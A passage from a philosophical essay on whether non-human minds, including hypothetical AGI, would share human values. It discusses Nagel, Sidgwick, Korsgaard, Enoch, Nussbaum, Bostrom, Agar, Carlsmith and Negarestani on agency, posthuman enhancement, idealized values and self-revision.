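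He also describes a case in which people could agree about what would be better and still not know what to do. After a car crash on a lonely road, your friends are badly hurt, and the only person nearby with a car has locked herself in the bathroom. You could probably get the keys by twisting her small grandchild's arm. The child's pain would be a lesser evil than leaving your friends without a hospital, but that doesn't seem to settle the matter. You are choosing the better outcome from a detached standpoint, but from your own you are trying to hurt a child, and the pain that gives you a reason to stop is also your reason for continuing. Nagel thinks the dilemma is real and has no natural resolution. The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that his whole book is about how to combine a particular person's perspective with an objective view that includes that person.

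### Sidgwick's axiom

Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian whose "point of view of the universe" Williams thought a fiction, leaves much less room for personal reasons. He starts from prudence. A sensible person doesn't prefer a small good today to a larger one next year just because it comes sooner. She thinks of her good as a whole, made up of what happens to her at different times. Sidgwick says we can likewise think of a universal good, made up of the goods of all individuals. It then seems self-evident to him that one individual's good is no more important, from the point of view of the universe, than another's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. He adds that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just a part of it. Together these imply that each of us should care about anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller,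 or where we are less sure of it or less able to bring it about.

The axiom doesn't specify what is good. Sidgwick thought only pleasant or desirable consciousness was ultimately good, but he argued for that separately.

Sidgwick also saw how an egoist could resist the argument for universal benevolence. If the egoist says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, he has to admit that other people's happiness is just as good. But he might say only that he ought to aim at his own happiness. Sidgwick found nothing irrational in this, because the difference between one person and another seemed to him real and important. He concluded that reason supports both egoism and universal benevolence, and that he couldn't show that the two always agree.

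Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer try to break the tie in their book on Sidgwick. They think a moral intuition is most reliable when it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers have reached it independently, and we can't plausibly explain it as a product of evolution or another process unrelated to truth. They think egoism fails the last condition, because we would expect natural selection to make creatures favour themselves and their relatives. It is harder to see why selection would favour equal concern for strangers. They suggest we grasp the axiom through a general capacity to reason, which our ancestors found useful for other things and which also lets us do higher mathematics.

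Philosophers dispute whether evolutionary explanations can discredit a belief in this way. Even if they can, an intuition could meet that condition and still be false for another reason. People could have come to believe in equal concern through religious teaching, or by extending ordinary sympathy to everyone. Careful thinkers also agree less than one might hope. Williams, for example, rejected the whole idea.

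### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Korsgaard doubts that it helps to say that some values are simply real. She thinks people are prepared to believe in such values only if they already feel sure that morality's demands are justified. As a *constructivist*, she thinks truths about reasons follow from the practical point of view and don't exist apart from it. This is the standpoint of someone who already values some things and has to decide what to do. Many constructivists expect agents who start with different values to end up with different reasons. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantians such as Korsgaard expect everyone to end up with the same ones.

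Korsgaard's argument begins with the fact that humans can step back from their impulses. Suppose a nurse wants to go home at the end of a long shift, but hears that a colleague hasn't turned up. Korsgaard thinks an animal in her place would just go, but the nurse can ask whether wanting to leave is a *reason* to leave. Until she answers, she can't act, or at least can't act on reflection.

To answer, she needs a principle, and since she is deciding for herself, it must be one she accepts as her own. Korsgaard, unlike Kant, stresses how little this establishes. The nurse's principle could be to do whatever she wants at the moment, or what is best for her over her whole life. So far, it need not be a principle that all rational beings could live by together.

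How she thinks of herself decides between these principles. As a nurse she has a reason to stay, and as a mother whose children are waiting she has a reason to go. Korsgaard calls each of these a *practical identity*, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Most practical identities are contingent, since the nurse could change jobs and might never have had children. But she couldn't give up all of them and still have a reason to do anything. She needs one because she can reflect and set her own ends, a capacity that Korsgaard, like Kant, calls "humanity". In this sense, a reflective visitor from another planet would have humanity too. Korsgaard argues that if the nurse treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she has to value the humanity that makes her need them. Anyone who acts for reasons is therefore committed to valuing their own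 humanity.

One might object that a source of value need not be valuable, just as an auction can set a painting's price without having a price itself. Korsgaard could reply that the nurse is deciding what to do, not explaining where values come from as an economist explains prices. If she concluded that it didn't matter whether creatures like her lived up to their identities, she would undermine both her reason to stay and her reason to go. This reply has some force, but it shows only what she must believe to keep acting for reasons. It doesn't show that this belief is true in the realist's sense, and Korsgaard doesn't intend it to.

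### From "mine" to "everyone's"

So far the nurse has to value only her own humanity. Korsgaard denies that consistency makes her value other people's as well. It makes her admit only that a stranger's humanity matters to the stranger, as hers does to her. Similarly, two runners can each admit that the other has an excellent reason to want to win, and neither has to slow down. Korsgaard adds that even if consistency did make the nurse value the stranger's humanity, it would give her a duty to herself to treat the stranger well, but the argument was meant to establish a duty to the stranger.

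Korsgaard tries to close the gap by denying that reasons are private. She borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there couldn't be a language only one person could understand. If a word means something, there must be a right and a wrong way to take it. On her reading, this requires someone to lay down a rule and someone who could break it. She thinks reasons are similar. If you call a woman's name in the street, she can't hear it as mere noise. You have given her something to respond to, and if she keeps walking, she is ignoring you and needs a reason to do so.

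However, a reason can be public, in the sense that everyone can understand it, without being a reason for everyone. Nagel's pianist has a reason that everyone can understand but hardly anyone else has. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, but she has no reason to let him. The woman in the street may owe the caller a glance, but she may have no reason to do what he wants. The example shows that other people can make claims on us, which is more than an egoist usually admits, but we still need to know which claims to accept.

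In a paper on the reasons people can share, Korsgaard rejects Nagel's division of values into subjective and objective. She argues that values are instead *intersubjective* and depend on the structure of relations between people. On this view, the chess players do share some reasons, because they are playing a game together and neither should cheat. This seems right for people who already have something to do with each other. It helps less with strangers who would rather not have a relationship, and Williams's resisters might be such strangers.

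### Declining to be an agent

In *Universality and the Reflective Self* (1996), a commentary on Korsgaard, Nagel asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, rather than just watch what the rest of the person believes and does. He also asks why, if it does decide, it has to look for reasons that apply generally.

The philosopher David Enoch turned a similar worry into the best-known objection to arguments of this kind. His target is *constitutivism*, which he describes in *Shmagency revisited* (2011) as the hope of grounding what we ought to do in norms or aims that are part of what action is. The rules of chess are part of what chess is, so someone who moves her rook diagonally isn't playing chess. But she may not mind, and might prefer a game that differs from chess only in how the rooks move.

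In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), Enoch imagines a being that doesn't care whether it counts as an agent. Korsgaard tells it that it can't be an agent unless it values its own humanity. It replies that it is happy to be a *shmagent*, something very like an agent but without the commitments agents are supposed to have. It can still pursue what it likes and avoid what it doesn't. To persuade it, Korsgaard would have to give it a reason to be an agent, and it would then be persuaded by that reason rather than by her original argument.

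Kantians usually reply that nobody can really make this speech. A chess player can quit the game, but nobody can choose to quit agency, because choosing is something agents do. A shmagent who asks for a reason is already behaving like an agent. Enoch grants that we can't escape being agents, but he denies that this gives us a reason to care about the rules of agency, just as being unable to leave an exercise yard doesn't give a prisoner a reason to exercise.

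Another reply doesn't depend on whether anyone can escape agency. Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a parent can have reasons to feed her child whether or not she had a reason to become a parent. Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), also thinks philosophers have overrated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the norm built into agency gets its authority.

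The example of the parent gives Paakkunainen only limited support, because we already believe that children's needs matter. Korsgaard can't assume a similar belief about agency, since that is what she is trying to establish. Still, the reply shows that Enoch can't make his case just by asking "why be an agent?" He has to argue that nothing about agency could give an agent reasons, and his story about the shmagent doesn't settle that.

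The reply from inescapability is also weaker for other minds than for us. Humans can't help stepping back from their impulses, at least some of the time, but we don't know that every intelligent creature does. One that planned brilliantly but never asked whether its aims were worth having would not be an agent in Korsgaard's sense, even though it had never refused to be one.

### What a non-human reasoner might conclude

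Nagel predicts that if a creature with no human ancestry reasoned very well and felt anything like pain, it should come to think that its own pain was bad and that other creatures' pain was bad too. In *Mind and Cosmos* he describes this as generalising from one's own suffering, so that the suffering an action would cause another creature counts against doing it. The prediction is fairly narrow, because a creature that had never felt pain would lack the evidence his argument starts from. It could see us snatch our hands off stoves and infer that something mattered to us, but it wouldn't know what pain is like, much as we don't know what eggs taste like to a cockroach.

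Nagel would expect the creature to differ from us in many other ways. He doubts that there are fair principles by which beings with sufficiently diverse values could live together, and says that there may be no such thing as "intergalactic political theory". He also allows that the creature might behave badly, since he thinks being bad means recognising what morality requires and refusing to do it.

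On Sidgwick's view, any mind that properly understood the axiom that everyone's good matters equally should accept it, whether or not that mind had ever suffered. But it might still have very odd ideas about what people's good is, so we could agree with it about fairness and be alarmed by what it planned to do to us.

Williams doubted that alien scientists would share our ethics. Korsgaard replies that a scientist has already asked what she ought to believe and decided that the question was worth pursuing. The aliens must therefore have some notion of "good" and "right", which Korsgaard treats as names for problems that any reflective creature faces. They may solve these problems differently if their circumstances differ, but if we could see their values as solutions, there would be a kind of convergence. This claim is much weaker than her claim that anyone who acts for reasons must value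 humanity. If the stronger claim is true, even the emperor Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people, whatever he enjoys. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the view of Sharon Street, a critic of Korsgaard, who thinks that a perfectly consistent Caligula might have no such reason.

Two creatures that reason equally well might also have different reasons because their customs or bodies differ, and these differences are neither demands of reason nor personal tastes. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, gives the example of Igor, who joins the queue at a museum because it never seriously occurs to him to push past everyone. Walden compares norms like this to grammar, which people learn from others and can't change at will, although it could have been different. He thinks bodies matter in a similar way, since Igor reaches for his teacup only because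 he can't lift it with his mind. If Walden is right that customs and bodies help to settle which judgements are correct for an agent, a species with different ones could disagree with us without being mistaken.

Meeting one clever and ruthless creature would not refute any of these philosophers. Nagel could say that it knew pain was bad and didn't care. Sidgwick's defenders could say that it hadn't reflected carefully enough, and Korsgaard that it hadn't seen what its own reasons committed it to. For a fair test, they would have to define good reasoning beforehand, without including the moral conclusions they hope for. Agreement among several species that had never met would be more informative. If they all came to think that a stranger's pain matters, they might have reached that view by reasoning, or because they had all evolved in groups and needed to get along.

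## The view that human experience can be extended from within

Nagel, Sidgwick and Korsgaard look for values that any reasoning mind should accept. In her essay *Transcending Humanity* (1990), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum asks the narrower question of how far a human being can go beyond ordinary human life and still have a life that is good for a human being. She thinks people can go a long way, but only by going deeper into human life. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who favours using technology to enhance people, thinks people could gain capacities that no human has had, and that their present values may already give them reasons to do so. Both want to add to human experience without discarding it, but they disagree about how much people can add before losing what they had.

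### What Odysseus turned down

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso keeps Odysseus on her island for seven years and offers to make him immortal and ageless if he stays. He admits that his wife Penelope is less beautiful than Calypso and will grow old and die. He still wants to go home, even though he expects to suffer more at sea.

Nussbaum thinks Odysseus is right to refuse Calypso's offer of immortality, because many of the things we admire in people make sense only for beings with roughly human limits. Courage means risking something serious, and Homer's gods can't lose their lives. A runner's victory is impressive because human legs can only do so much, so winning a footrace would be little achievement for a god who can cross the sea in a moment. Parents who know their child could die love her in a way that parents of an immortal child could not.

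Nussbaum thinks it is reasonable to fight hunger and illness, and to want to go beyond what most people manage. Someone might learn to notice far more about her friends than most of us do, or to be fair to people she dislikes. This is transcendence from within. Nussbaum rejects the idea that transcendence from outside, which means leaving the conditions of human life behind and living as another kind of being, would be a better life *for us*. *Judaism and Theology in Martha Nussbaum's Ethics* (2003), an essay that looks for a place for Jewish theology in her work, points out that her view seems to leave no role for religious ethics. Many believers would say they hope for the kind of transcendence she rejects.

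Nussbaum's argument shows that some excellences need limits of some kind, but not that they need the limits we happen to have. A woman who expects to live for four hundred years is still brave if she runs into a burning house, and she has more to lose than we do. We also value some excellences, such as a firefighter's bravery, largely because of the trouble they deal with, and that is no reason to preserve the trouble. The argument seems strong against Calypso's offer of a life without risk, but weaker against a much longer life or a much better memory.

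It is also hard to tell from the story what Odysseus is refusing. To accept Calypso's offer of immortality, he would have to give up Penelope, his son and Ithaca, so he may be refusing just because he misses his wife. If Calypso had offered to make his whole household immortal and he had still said no, he would have been choosing a mortal life.

### A longer and larger life

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a *posthuman* as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. The three capacities he considers are staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating things like music and jokes), and feeling. A woman who stayed fully fit for two hundred years would count as posthuman even if nothing else about her changed. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very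 good, and that most people alive now could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and he sets aside the costs, the risks and the effects on society.

Bostrom presents this as a modest extension of what people already value. People fit air bags and go to the doctor because they want to stay alive and well, and it would be strange if this stopped being worth wanting at some fixed age. He admits that people often say otherwise. In one survey, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But when they were asked whether reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress, 64 per cent said yes. Bostrom suspects that people gave the answer they thought they should to the first question, and took the second more seriously because it sounded like a practical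 choice. The second question may instead have made them picture a healthy old age.

Bostrom also appeals to the people best placed to judge. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health. The people who might have had to decide for them expected them to give up much more time. Bostrom suggests that talent works similarly, since gifted musicians seem at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music. He concedes that the musicians may have become good because they were unusually keen to begin with. Even without that problem, a ninety-year-old who wants another year is judging something much like the year she has just had, so her answer is little evidence of whether she would enjoy being nine hundred.

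Bostrom relies on an analogy to discuss lives very different from ours. A tribe has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and reports plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon. The villagers could reasonably guess that something valuable is out there before anyone has explored it. Bostrom thinks the range of possible posthuman lives is likewise so much larger than the range of human lives that it would be surprising if all the best lives were human.

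This is a good reason to explore other kinds of experience, but a weaker reason to adopt one. Some of them are probably bad, and someone who has remade her own mind may not be able to change back if she dislikes the result. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, objects that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that it is better than being human, and he doesn't think Bostrom has shown that it is.

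### Values we may not know we have

If a posthuman life contained feelings that no human can have, it is hard to see how those feelings could matter to us now. In his earlier essay *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom answers with a theory that the American philosopher David Lewis set out in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989). In Bostrom's summary, something is a value for you if you would *desire to desire* it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible.

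Both parts of this condition matter. A smoker may know cigarettes as well as anyone could and still wish he didn't crave them. He desires to smoke but doesn't desire to desire it, so smoking is not a value for him. A teenager may find string quartets dull, but if he learned to hear the four parts, he might be glad to want to listen. On Lewis's theory, quartets would then already be a value for him, even though he finds them dull now.

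Bostrom's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Something is a value for you if you would desire to desire it, given perfect acquaintance and clear thinking.
2. You may be unable to become acquainted with some things using the capacities you have now.
3. You may still be disposed, as you are now, to desire to desire some of those things if you did become acquainted with them.
4. So some things you can't yet grasp may already be values for you.

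Bostrom's view is an extension from within because the values come from dispositions that people already have, much as a lump of sugar is soluble even while it is dry. They don't come from the universe or from some superior creature. He compares our position to that of a child who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love.

Bostrom concludes only that there may be such values. He also points out that nobody alive is perfectly rational, well informed or acquainted with posthuman life, so even if everyone wanted to become posthuman, doing so might not be valuable on a theory of this kind.

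The third step is the doubtful one. The teenager can come to know a quartet with the ears and brain he has, but a person could get to know a wholly new emotion only if someone first altered her brain, and the alteration might also change what she was disposed to want. If a chemist turned a pebble into sugar and it then dissolved, that would not show the pebble had been soluble. It isn't obvious whether the child who has yet to know romantic love is more like the teenager or the person whose brain is altered. Most people would say love will be good for her when she is older, but fewer would say it is one of her values at seven.

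The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a related objection. Dogs have a far better sense of smell than we do, but we don't think that gives us reason to adopt any of their values. He sees no more reason to adopt the values that posthumans would have because of their superior minds or senses. In a letter printed in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), Bostrom replies that he is asking people to examine their own values, some of which they could fully realise only with posthuman capacities, and not to defer to posthumans, who could be mistaken or morally corrupt. Agar thinks that everyone has reason to want an end to horrible diseases. Bostrom says that if we eliminated all lethal diseases and people kept dying of other causes at the current rate, they would live about a thousand years on average.

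This is a fair answer about health, but it doesn't need Lewis's theory, because people already understand why health is good. The theory is supposed to help with goods that nobody can yet understand, and Agar's comparison still applies to those. If a man with a dog's sense of smell came to love lamp-posts, we would need some way to decide whether he had discovered a value he already held or acquired a new one.

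### Losing what one already values

Agar objects only to *radical* enhancement, which takes people far beyond what any human can do. John Danaher notes in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) that Agar had earlier defended letting parents choose some of their children's genes. In *Humanity's End*, Agar argues that experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. People who changed so much that they were no longer human could lose their connection to the people and activities they now have reason to care about.

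Suppose a woman's mind is altered so that she thinks a thousand times faster than her husband. She remembers loving their long conversations, but she now waits what feels like hours for him to finish a sentence. She may have other pleasures and may not regret the change. Agar argues that before the change she had a good reason not to let this happen, and that her contentment afterwards does not cancel that reason.

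Bostrom thinks we can lose some of our reasons without harm. Humans have a reason to sleep only as long as they need sleep, so this is no reason to refuse a change that would let them do without it. But a father's love for his daughter is an excellent reason not to take a pill that would make him indifferent to her, even though he would no longer want to look after her once he had taken it. Bostrom accepts that some people have interests like the father's. He imagines a Mr Bloggs, whose deepest commitment is never to act against his wife's most important wishes. One of those wishes is that he not become posthuman, so becoming posthuman might be bad for him even if it made him healthier and cleverer. Bostrom calls this a special case and says that people could keep most of their commitments at least as well with greater capacities.

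That is probably true of finishing a novel or supporting a charity. It is less clear for friendship and marriage, which depend on two people being able to share a life. Bostrom's best answer is that people could make the change in a way that protects these things. He thinks someone is most likely to remain the same person if she

- changes gradually and freely chooses each step,
- gains new capacities without losing old ones, and can still use the old ones from time to time,
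- keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships,
- can fit the change into her own understanding of her life.

The woman who can no longer bear to talk to her husband does not meet these conditions. The conditions also bring Bostrom much closer to Nussbaum than the word "posthuman" suggests. Cohen's reasons for preserving what we already have leave room for changes of this kind. According to *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, those reasons might count only against changes that would undermine our nature.

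In both the paper and the letter, Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Children also lose touch with much of what they value, and nobody thinks they should stay children. Growing up may not meet a strict standard for remaining the same person, but we don't think it is bad for a child. If the standard is loose enough for growing up to meet it, becoming posthuman might meet it too. He adds that if people had always matured into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune.

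The last point would also justify changes for the worse. If everyone lost interest in other people at fifty and took up counting pebbles, the pebble-counters would wrongly pity a man of sixty who still enjoyed having friends. We approve of growing up partly because we can say what adults gain, and partly because adults remember childhood and can still play with children.

Agar also replies, in his later book *Truly Human Enhancement*, by defining adulthood as the stage at which a being has the resources to make final and decisive plans for its life. Childhood prepares for this stage, so a child's values are provisional in a way that an adult's aren't. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar argues that bad planners and precocious children don't refute this, because his definition concerns who has authority over a life, not who is wisest. If people kept enhancing themselves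 radically, they might never reach a stage at which their plans were final.

The distinction explains why parents may overrule a child who wants to live on ice cream, and why nobody may force an adult to become posthuman. It is less helpful for an adult who *wants* to become posthuman, since she would be using the authority Agar says she has. A woman who leaves a law firm at forty to become a nun also gives up plans she once thought final, without becoming a child again. Agar could reply that the nun can still understand the lawyer she used to be, and perhaps that is what matters.

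In a review of *Truly Human Enhancement*, the reviewer wonders whether Agar is in a similar position to Southern segregationists, who also thought that the changes they resisted would destroy their fundamental values. The comparison shows that feeling threatened is poor evidence that a change is bad. But segregation was wrong because of what it did to black Americans, and nothing similar is wrong with wanting to go on understanding one's husband.

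### Which better version of you?

Lewis's theory seems to offer a way to settle such disputes, by asking whether someone would want a strange new life for herself if she knew all about it and thought clearly. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines theories of this kind, on which what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. They are attractive because they allow that people can be wrong about their own values. For example, a man who wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing it is a simple robot with no feelings, would stop caring about its happiness if he learned the truth.

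Carlsmith accepts much of this view, and he imagines a version of himself with all the relevant information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines. It says the point is a bit like happiness, or abstract jazz, and that the closest short answer to whether any of it is conscious is "no". Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but the being tells him this would be a terrible mistake. It may see something precious that he can't, or the process of becoming so well informed may have made it alien to him. By Lewis's test, its opinion should count for a great deal, but it is hard to know whether it still speaks for him.

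The same difficulty comes up on a smaller scale. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do this to her. If her ideal self has read everything, that self is an egoist. She would call the book brainwashing before reading it and say afterwards that it had opened her eyes. Her ideal self's verdict on the book depends on whether that self has read it, so she can't use the verdict to decide whether her ideal self should have read it.

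Full information may not pick out a single ideal self, because a person who meets the same books and experiences in a different order may end up with different values, even if she eventually gets through all of them. She also can't learn from information alone how to settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. And if she has to become something like a god to hold all the information, it isn't clear why that being should have authority over her. Carlsmith asks what an ant would value if it knew everything, and doubts that we would learn much from the answer about what is good for the ant. This is close to Agar's worry about the dog.

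Another option is to let the person choose how to be idealised. She might trust the version of herself that thinks calmly, or the one with the most sympathy. But people are often as torn about this as about anything else, and a person's present choice could be a mistake. Carlsmith also asks why desires about desires should outrank ordinary ones, since both are only desires. This question applies directly to Lewis. A monk who longs for company but wishes he didn't may be failing to live up to a value, or his ideals may have taught him to be ashamed of a need.

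She can't choose a method by asking which one her ideal self would use, because she first has to know which self is ideal. Many methods would also produce a self who approves of the method used. If someone brainwashed her thoroughly enough, she would agree afterwards that brainwashing was the right way to find out what she valued.

Different idealisations might still agree about much. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many plausible versions of himself would want to spend their lives eating bricks, and he is fairly confident that torturing cats would be a mistake for him. Idealisations may also agree about the more familiar part of Bostrom's case, since most ways of making a person better informed and more thoughtful would probably leave her wanting to be healthy and to understand things. They seem much less likely to agree about emotions that she would need a different brain to feel. If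 they disagree, whether those emotions are already among her values on Lewis's theory depends on which idealisation is used, and the theory doesn't specify one.

Carlsmith concludes that people have to do some of the choosing themselves. They can treat their imagined better selves as advisers, and may have good reason to listen, but they don't have to obey. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the *Harry Potter* villain, Carlsmith thought the friend could reject that self. Bostrom's villagers would then be free to explore, but also to turn back from a life they would have loved once they were in it.

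Odysseus is in a similar position. If he spent a century as a god and then thought clearly about both lives, he might be glad that he had stayed with Calypso. If he went home first, grew old with Penelope and only then learned what immortality was like, he might be glad that he had left. Both versions of him would know both lives, and Lewis's theory gives him no reason to trust either version's judgment over the other's.

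## The view that reason can rebuild the conditions of human thought

Carlsmith's advice to choose among one's imagined better selves assumes that people will choose with the minds they already have. The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani thinks people can also rebuild those minds. In his view, we can learn by reasoning which features of human thought any mind would need and which are accidents of our bodies, languages and societies, and then change the accidental ones. He makes this argument in the essay *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI* and at greater length in his book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018).

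He approaches the question through artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical artificial mind with at least all the abilities of a human one. He asks what such a machine would have to share with us, hoping to learn which of our features are essential. He calls this treating ourselves as a *toy model*, a model simple enough to make its hidden assumptions explicit.

### What shapes experience unnoticed

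Negarestani adapts the phrase *transcendental structure* from Kant and uses it to mean a condition that shapes what a mind can experience and think. Some of these conditions are bodily, such as the nervous system and the way we move. Others are linguistic, such as what a language can express and the logic built into it. He also includes economic, cultural and political arrangements, and the frameworks within which scientists build theories. These structures can reinforce one another. For example, a woman whose language puts a tense on every verb and whose employer pays her by the hour has two reasons to think of time as something that passes and runs out.

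Kant treated space and time as fixed forms of human experience. Negarestani finds this too passive, and follows the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel in thinking that a mind can use reason to question even the most basic ways it organises experience.

Everyone who describes intelligence does so from within structures like these, including people who say that humans are nothing special. Negarestani thinks such people are especially likely to slip human features into their theories, because they have stopped studying what shapes human thought. A 2018 conversation between Negarestani and Mackay, the editor of *Intelligence and Spirit*, includes the question of why on earth an AGI would want to make coffee that tastes good to humans.

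### The direction of time

His most detailed example comes from physics. Milk stirred into coffee doesn't separate again. Physicists say that entropy has increased, which means roughly that the molecules have moved into a much more common kind of arrangement, since there are vastly more ways for milk to be mixed than unmixed. The laws governing single molecules work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann tried to explain the one-way change by counting arrangements.

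But the counting argument has no direction in time either. If you find a half-mixed cup, the argument that it will probably be more mixed in a minute also implies that it was probably more mixed a minute ago, which nobody believes. So the puzzle is why entropy was so low in the past. Boltzmann came to suspect that time has no direction for the universe as a whole, just as space has no up or down, and that living things call one direction "the past" because entropy is lower that way.

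Negarestani thinks Boltzmann did not see the full extent of the problem. Boltzmann's original proof assumed that molecules move independently before they collide but not afterwards, and nothing in the laws of motion justifies treating before and after differently. According to Negarestani, Boltzmann had carried the human experience of time into a theory that was supposed to be free of it.

The example shows that a habit of experience can go unnoticed in a theory that makes no reference to humans, and that people can find it by reasoning. It is weaker evidence that they can change the experience itself, since Boltzmann presumably still remembered the past and not the future. Negarestani accepts that our sense of time is useful and that we can keep relying on it, as long as we don't assume that the world is like that too. He also asks whether other agents could perceive time quite differently.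 They would need some way to order their impressions, but he sees no reason why that order would have to seem to them as it does to us.

### What an artificial mind should share with us

Negarestani calls a view of intelligence parochial when it mistakes local features of human beings for features of minds in general. *Hard parochialists* think general intelligence is only a large collection of simpler abilities, such as prediction and problem-solving, which are common in nature. Anyone who built enough of these and joined them together would have built a mind. Negarestani objects that this makes the idea of general intelligence too thin to explain anything. He thinks hard parochialists have more in common than they realise with sceptics who say that no machine could think. Both identify the human being with a particular kind of body and experience, and they disagree only about how much this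 matters. (He wrote before large language models, which learn by predicting text, made it a practical question how far prediction can go.)

*Soft parochialists* start from what humans can do, and would want a machine to weigh values, act on its knowledge, bargain, persuade and revise its own aims, whatever it was made of. Negarestani thinks this is necessary but not enough, because a designer who copies human abilities may also copy accidental human ways of using them. For instance, she might give a machine the ability to plan and unknowingly give it our habit of caring more about next week than next year. He thinks an artificial mind should mirror our capacities for judgement and self-revision but not the local structure of our experience.

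Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* follows the education of an imaginary robot called Kanzi to find out what a mind needs. Le (2019) describes this thought experiment in *Spirit in the Crypt*, a review that sides with Negarestani's opponents. At first Kanzi has sensors and a few built-in preferences. It registers something fuzzy and grey moving near something black, but has no concept of a monkey or of itself. It then meets two robots that already have a language. Their reports sometimes contradict its impressions, and it learns to distinguish how things seem from how they are. Negarestani concludes that a mind needs language and a community whose members can correct one another.

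He divides the work of rebuilding ourselves into stages:

1. People work out which features of a mind are necessary and which are contingent, and how far the contingent ones distort their picture of the world.
2. They explore how the contingent structures could vary, and what new abilities the variations might bring.
3. They build what they have found worth building, by enhancing or replacing structures they have now.

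The first stage is the hardest to trust. Kanzi's story may show that language and company are enough to turn a simple robot into a thinker, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. Le argues that Negarestani has declared two features of human intelligence necessary for all intelligence, which would make him the parochial one. The book's answer to sceptics about reason is that they have to use language and reasons to make their case. That is true of human critics, but it doesn't follow that everything intelligent has to use them. People who know only one kind of reasoner are badly placed to say what all reasoners share. The later stages might help, since anyone who built a very different mind could discover that they had been wrong about which features all reasoners share.

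### What makes a revision an improvement

A mind that can change its own structure can also make itself worse. Negarestani says that intelligence strives to better itself, and he calls what it strives towards *the Good*, after Plato. On Le's account, the Good is the process of making the world and ourselves more intelligible. "Better" then seems to mean "better for understanding", and one could ask why understanding should come first. Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019), a largely admiring review of the book, lists this among the questions it leaves open: "Why should intelligence be seen as a virtue?"

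Negarestani comes closest to an answer in *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, a summary of his position to which he says he now has some objections. He argues there that the capacity for self-revision distinguishes human beings, and that if we want to go on making sense of ourselves as human, we have to commit to revising ourselves together. Enoch invented the shmagent to resist this kind of argument. A fisherman who is content with his life might hear that he is failing to be fully human in this sense and still prefer to go fishing.

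Negarestani's remarks to Mackay about physics suggest a more useful standard, though he doesn't offer it as one. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but it had to account for Newton's results as a special case. Similarly, a revised way of thinking might count as an improvement if it explained what the old way got right and went further.

He says more about standards in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), an essay in the online magazine Triple Ampersand. He admits that a creature able to revise itself can "manufacture better errors as easily as better truths". He therefore argues that its revisions must face counterarguments, attempts to repeat its results, and a real possibility of being proved wrong. These tests must be public in the sense that people can contest a claim, not that the majority decides.

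Such tests work well for beliefs. If engineers gave people a sense of magnetic north, anyone could check their reports with a compass. But Negarestani also told Mackay that people could devise new emotions, which are harder to test. If engineers found a way to remove jealousy, researchers could find out whether people without it slept better or stayed married longer. People would still have to decide how much these things mattered, and whether love without any jealousy had lost something. Public argument would expose some bad reasons on both sides, but it might leave two groups with opposite answers, each consistent. People can use Negarestani's tests to avoid fooling themselves about what a change does, but not to decide what to want from it.

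### What is left of "the human"

In the 2025 essay, Negarestani says that the *inhuman* is a power of revision inside human beings, not something outside them. He criticises both humanists who revere a fixed human nature and anti-humanists who want to destroy it, because both assume it exists. He compares our present image of ourselves to a portrait drawn in sand, which a wave erases, leaving the sand free for a new drawing.

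On this view, "human" becomes a status that anything able to make judgements and take responsibility for them could hold, including an animal or a machine. Those who grant the status must also respect the holder's freedom. Negarestani compares future minds to grown children, who can honour their parents without letting their parents decide what they become.

Williams meant something very different by "human". The rescuers who hear that a human being is in the burning building don't ask whether it can revise its commitments, and a newborn baby can't. Negarestani could reply that babies matter for other reasons and that he is using the word in a different sense. But his sense is very close to "rational agent", and it is not clear what calling such an agent "human" adds. The label may encourage people to extend the loyalty they feel to their own species to quite different minds, without giving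 them a reason to. Negarestani himself says in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, an earlier essay in e-flux, that what humanism turns into may bear little or no resemblance to what set it in motion.

Making someone's humanity depend on passing a test can also be dangerous. The review *Stupidity & Geist* complains that the book calls for the decolonisation of thought without discussing Sylvia Wynter or Frantz Fanon. Both wrote about how European ideas of the human had excluded black and colonised people. Those who decide what counts as good reasoning can use that power to exclude others. Public criticism might expose this abuse, but only if people already listen to those it harms.

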